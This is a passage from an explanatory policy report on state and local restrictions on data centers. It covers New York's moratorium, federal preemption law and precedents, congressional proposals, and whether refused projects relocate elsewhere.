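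The order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). How much computing that represents depends on what a megawatt costs, and the two Wisconsin projects give a rough range:

at Janesville's cost: $10 billion / $10 million per MW = 1,000 MW

at Port Washington's cost: $10 billion / $4.3 million per MW = about 2,300 MW

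Developers had asked to connect more than 12 gigawatts of large loads in New York. If the $10 billion figure is about right, most of those requests were for projects that had not reached the permit stage, and many might never have reached it.

Trump demanded that New York reverse the pause immediately, and Hochul refused within hours (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). Federal law may limit how long she can delay decisions on air permits. The Clean Air Act gives permitting agencies one year to grant or deny a complete application from a large new source of pollution, and a developer could try to enforce that deadline in court.

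In April, Maine's governor vetoed a bill that would have paused data centers above 20 megawatts for 18 months. She did so after legislators declined to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. Maine still abolished its tax incentives for data centers, and in November its voters approved three local moratoria and a partial ban. New York Governor Kathy Hochul also plans to ask her state's legislature to reconsider tax incentives in 2027.

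A state that ends a tax break makes data centers more expensive but doesn't ban them. If it ends an exemption from a 6 percent sales tax, a developer that installs $5 billion of servers pays $300 million more, and pays the tax again on their replacements. The added cost could push a project into a neighboring state that has kept its exemption.

By July, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict data centers, according to Data Center Watch. Most of the restrictions in force were still local. The group had earlier counted $98 billion in projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. That total includes postponed projects, so it overstates what developers lost for good. *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI advocates fear other Democratic politicians will follow Hochul.

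### Why an executive order is not enough

The states' general power to protect health, safety and welfare includes zoning, which they delegate to local governments. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but an executive order does so only if Congress or the Constitution gave the president authority over the matter. No statute gives the president authority over where private data centers are built.

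Declaring AI a national security priority would not give the president authority to override state and local refusals. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not do so without authority from Congress, even though the army needed steel.

Trump can still sue states or withhold money from them. His *Executive Order 14365* (2025) directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, for example by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It also directs the Commerce Department to deny some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows.

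A lawsuit claiming that a local data center ban violates the Constitution's Commerce Clause would probably fail. Judges usually uphold a rule that treats local and outside companies alike, unless its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A town that bans every data center, whoever owns it, could cite cleaner air and less noise as local benefits.

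A state can overrule its own towns much more easily, because it gave most of them their zoning power. Reason magazine notes that several states have overruled towns that resisted new housing. It doubts that they will do the same for data centers, since a growing number of governors, including some who once welcomed the industry, are now restricting it.

### What Congress would have to write

Congress could almost certainly override local zoning of data centers, because it can regulate activities that affect interstate commerce. It could give developers a federal right to build, which judges would enforce against conflicting local rules. It could not order a county to issue a permit, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) and *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress may not command state or local officials to carry out federal policy.

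Such a law would have to settle several questions:

- which data centers qualify, for example by size or by military use
- whether it overrides only bans and moratoria, or also zoning decisions about single sites
- which local rules survive, such as noise limits and building codes
- how long a local government has to decide, and which court or agency hears the developer's appeal

The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Reason cites as a precedent, limits local governments' power to refuse cell towers. They still decide where towers go, but they may not effectively prohibit wireless service. They must decide within a reasonable time, put any refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence. The company can sue if a government breaks these rules.

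A similar law for data centers would probably defeat Monterey Park's ban, but a city could still refuse a particular site for good reasons. The law would put the burden of proof on a city that refuses a project, whereas Harwood's measure would have required substantial evidence before the city could approve a large one.

### Power over lines and pipelines

Congress has given federal officials far more control over the infrastructure that supplies data centers. Under the Natural Gas Act, once FERC approves an interstate gas pipeline, the pipeline company can take land from unwilling owners if it pays fair compensation. FERC's approval also generally overrides local zoning rules that would block the pipeline.

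Federal power over electric lines is weaker. States normally decide where lines go, but in 2005 Congress gave FERC a backup role in corridors that the Energy Department designates as nationally important. A 2021 amendment made clear that FERC can approve a line there even if a state has rejected it. FERC issued no permits under this power in the first 19 years after Congress granted it.

Neither power covers the data center itself. FERC could approve a gas pipeline to the edge of Monterey Park, but the city's ban would still prevent anyone from building a data center there. FERC's 2026 orders on grid connections also left states to decide where data centers can be built.

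One county's refusal can stop a pipeline, a problem Coleman describes as an anticommons, but a data center can be built elsewhere. Congress therefore has less reason to override local governments on data centers than on pipelines, unless so many localities refuse that developers run out of good sites.

### What the White House has offered to spare

Trump's December 2025 order only partly exempts state data center laws. The bill he asked his advisers to draft may still override them through "generally applicable permitting reforms", and the exemption doesn't apply to the order's litigation task force or its funding conditions. The Center for American Progress' *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* argues that the order therefore breaks the administration's promise to spare data center laws. To use the task force or the funding conditions against a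 zoning ban, federal lawyers would first have to show that the ban is an "AI law", a term the order doesn't define.

In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* advised Congress not to preempt state zoning laws or states' authority to decide where AI infrastructure goes. But it also said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI development.

Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, calls the zoning exemption arguably the framework's most notable, but warns that it may be narrow. Officials could claim that other data center laws regulate AI development and can therefore be preempted. Monterey Park's ban plainly governs where data centers can be built, so it should be safe. New York's pause is more vulnerable to preemption because it suspends environmental permits and doesn't involve zoning.

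The bills proposed in Congress don't suggest much appetite for overruling local governments. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill would preserve states' authority over data center zoning, according to PYMNTS. A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A zoning rule is not obviously a law on AI development, so a judge would probably want clearer wording before letting such a clause override it.

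A June bill from Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, would protect local governments from developers' lawsuits when they refuse a data center (Ripon Advance, *Bresnahan's Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development*, 2026). He argues that a small borough may otherwise have to approve a project it doesn't want or spend its budget defending the refusal. In mid-September, Congress was not expected to vote on AI regulation soon, but the House was preparing to vote on a bill to shield residents from data center costs (St. George, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, 2026).

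Members of Congress have reason to be cautious about overriding local zoning, because voting to do so would publicly put them on the unpopular side of the issue. Opposition to data centers transformed the midterm campaign, according to Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, and candidates in several states had already blamed primary defeats on their support for a project.

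### Whether refused projects move

On this evidence, local refusal is the hardest of the obstacles for Washington to override. The president lacks the power, Congress has shown little interest in using its own, and the White House has told Congress to leave zoning alone. But even if a refusal stands, it may do little to slow AI if the developer can build elsewhere. Reason magazine makes this argument and calls federalism the industry's "best hope".

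Probability favors a developer that can choose among sites. In the earlier example, a project needed all 20 of its approvals, so every additional one reduced its chances. A developer with several possible sites needs only one to say yes. Suppose it has five, and each local government decides independently:

each refuses half the time: 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97 percent chance of at least one approval

each refuses nine times in ten: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent

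Local refusals therefore have to be very common before they stop a flexible developer. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so the 40 votes against data centers in November involved about 0.1 percent of them. That share understates the problem, because people tend to organize a vote where a developer wants to build, and few of the 39,000 places have enough land and power for a large campus. Refusals also aren't independent, because a statewide pause can affect all five sites at once. New York's order thus threatens developers more than any single town's ban.

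Good data on relocation is scarce because most counts of blocked projects don't record whether the developer built elsewhere. Individual cases show that moving is possible. In October 2025, Microsoft dropped plans for a data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. Three months later, the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant, where the company was already building, approved plans for 15 more data centers. Microsoft might have expanded there anyway, so the approval doesn't prove that the Caledonia project moved.

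The city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously in August 2025 not to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data center that would have used the city's water. The refusal didn't stop the project. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling design that needed much less water. State regulators approved the project's power contract in December.

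A local refusal causes a longer delay when the developer has already spent time waiting for power. The campus in the earlier example needs 48 months for a grid connection. If the town refuses after 12 months and the developer has to start again with another utility, the campus opens after 60 months. A developer that applied for power at two sites from the start would lose no time, though it would pay for a second set of studies and perhaps a second deposit. Local refusals therefore give developers another reason to file duplicate requests, which already make it hard for PJM to forecast demand.
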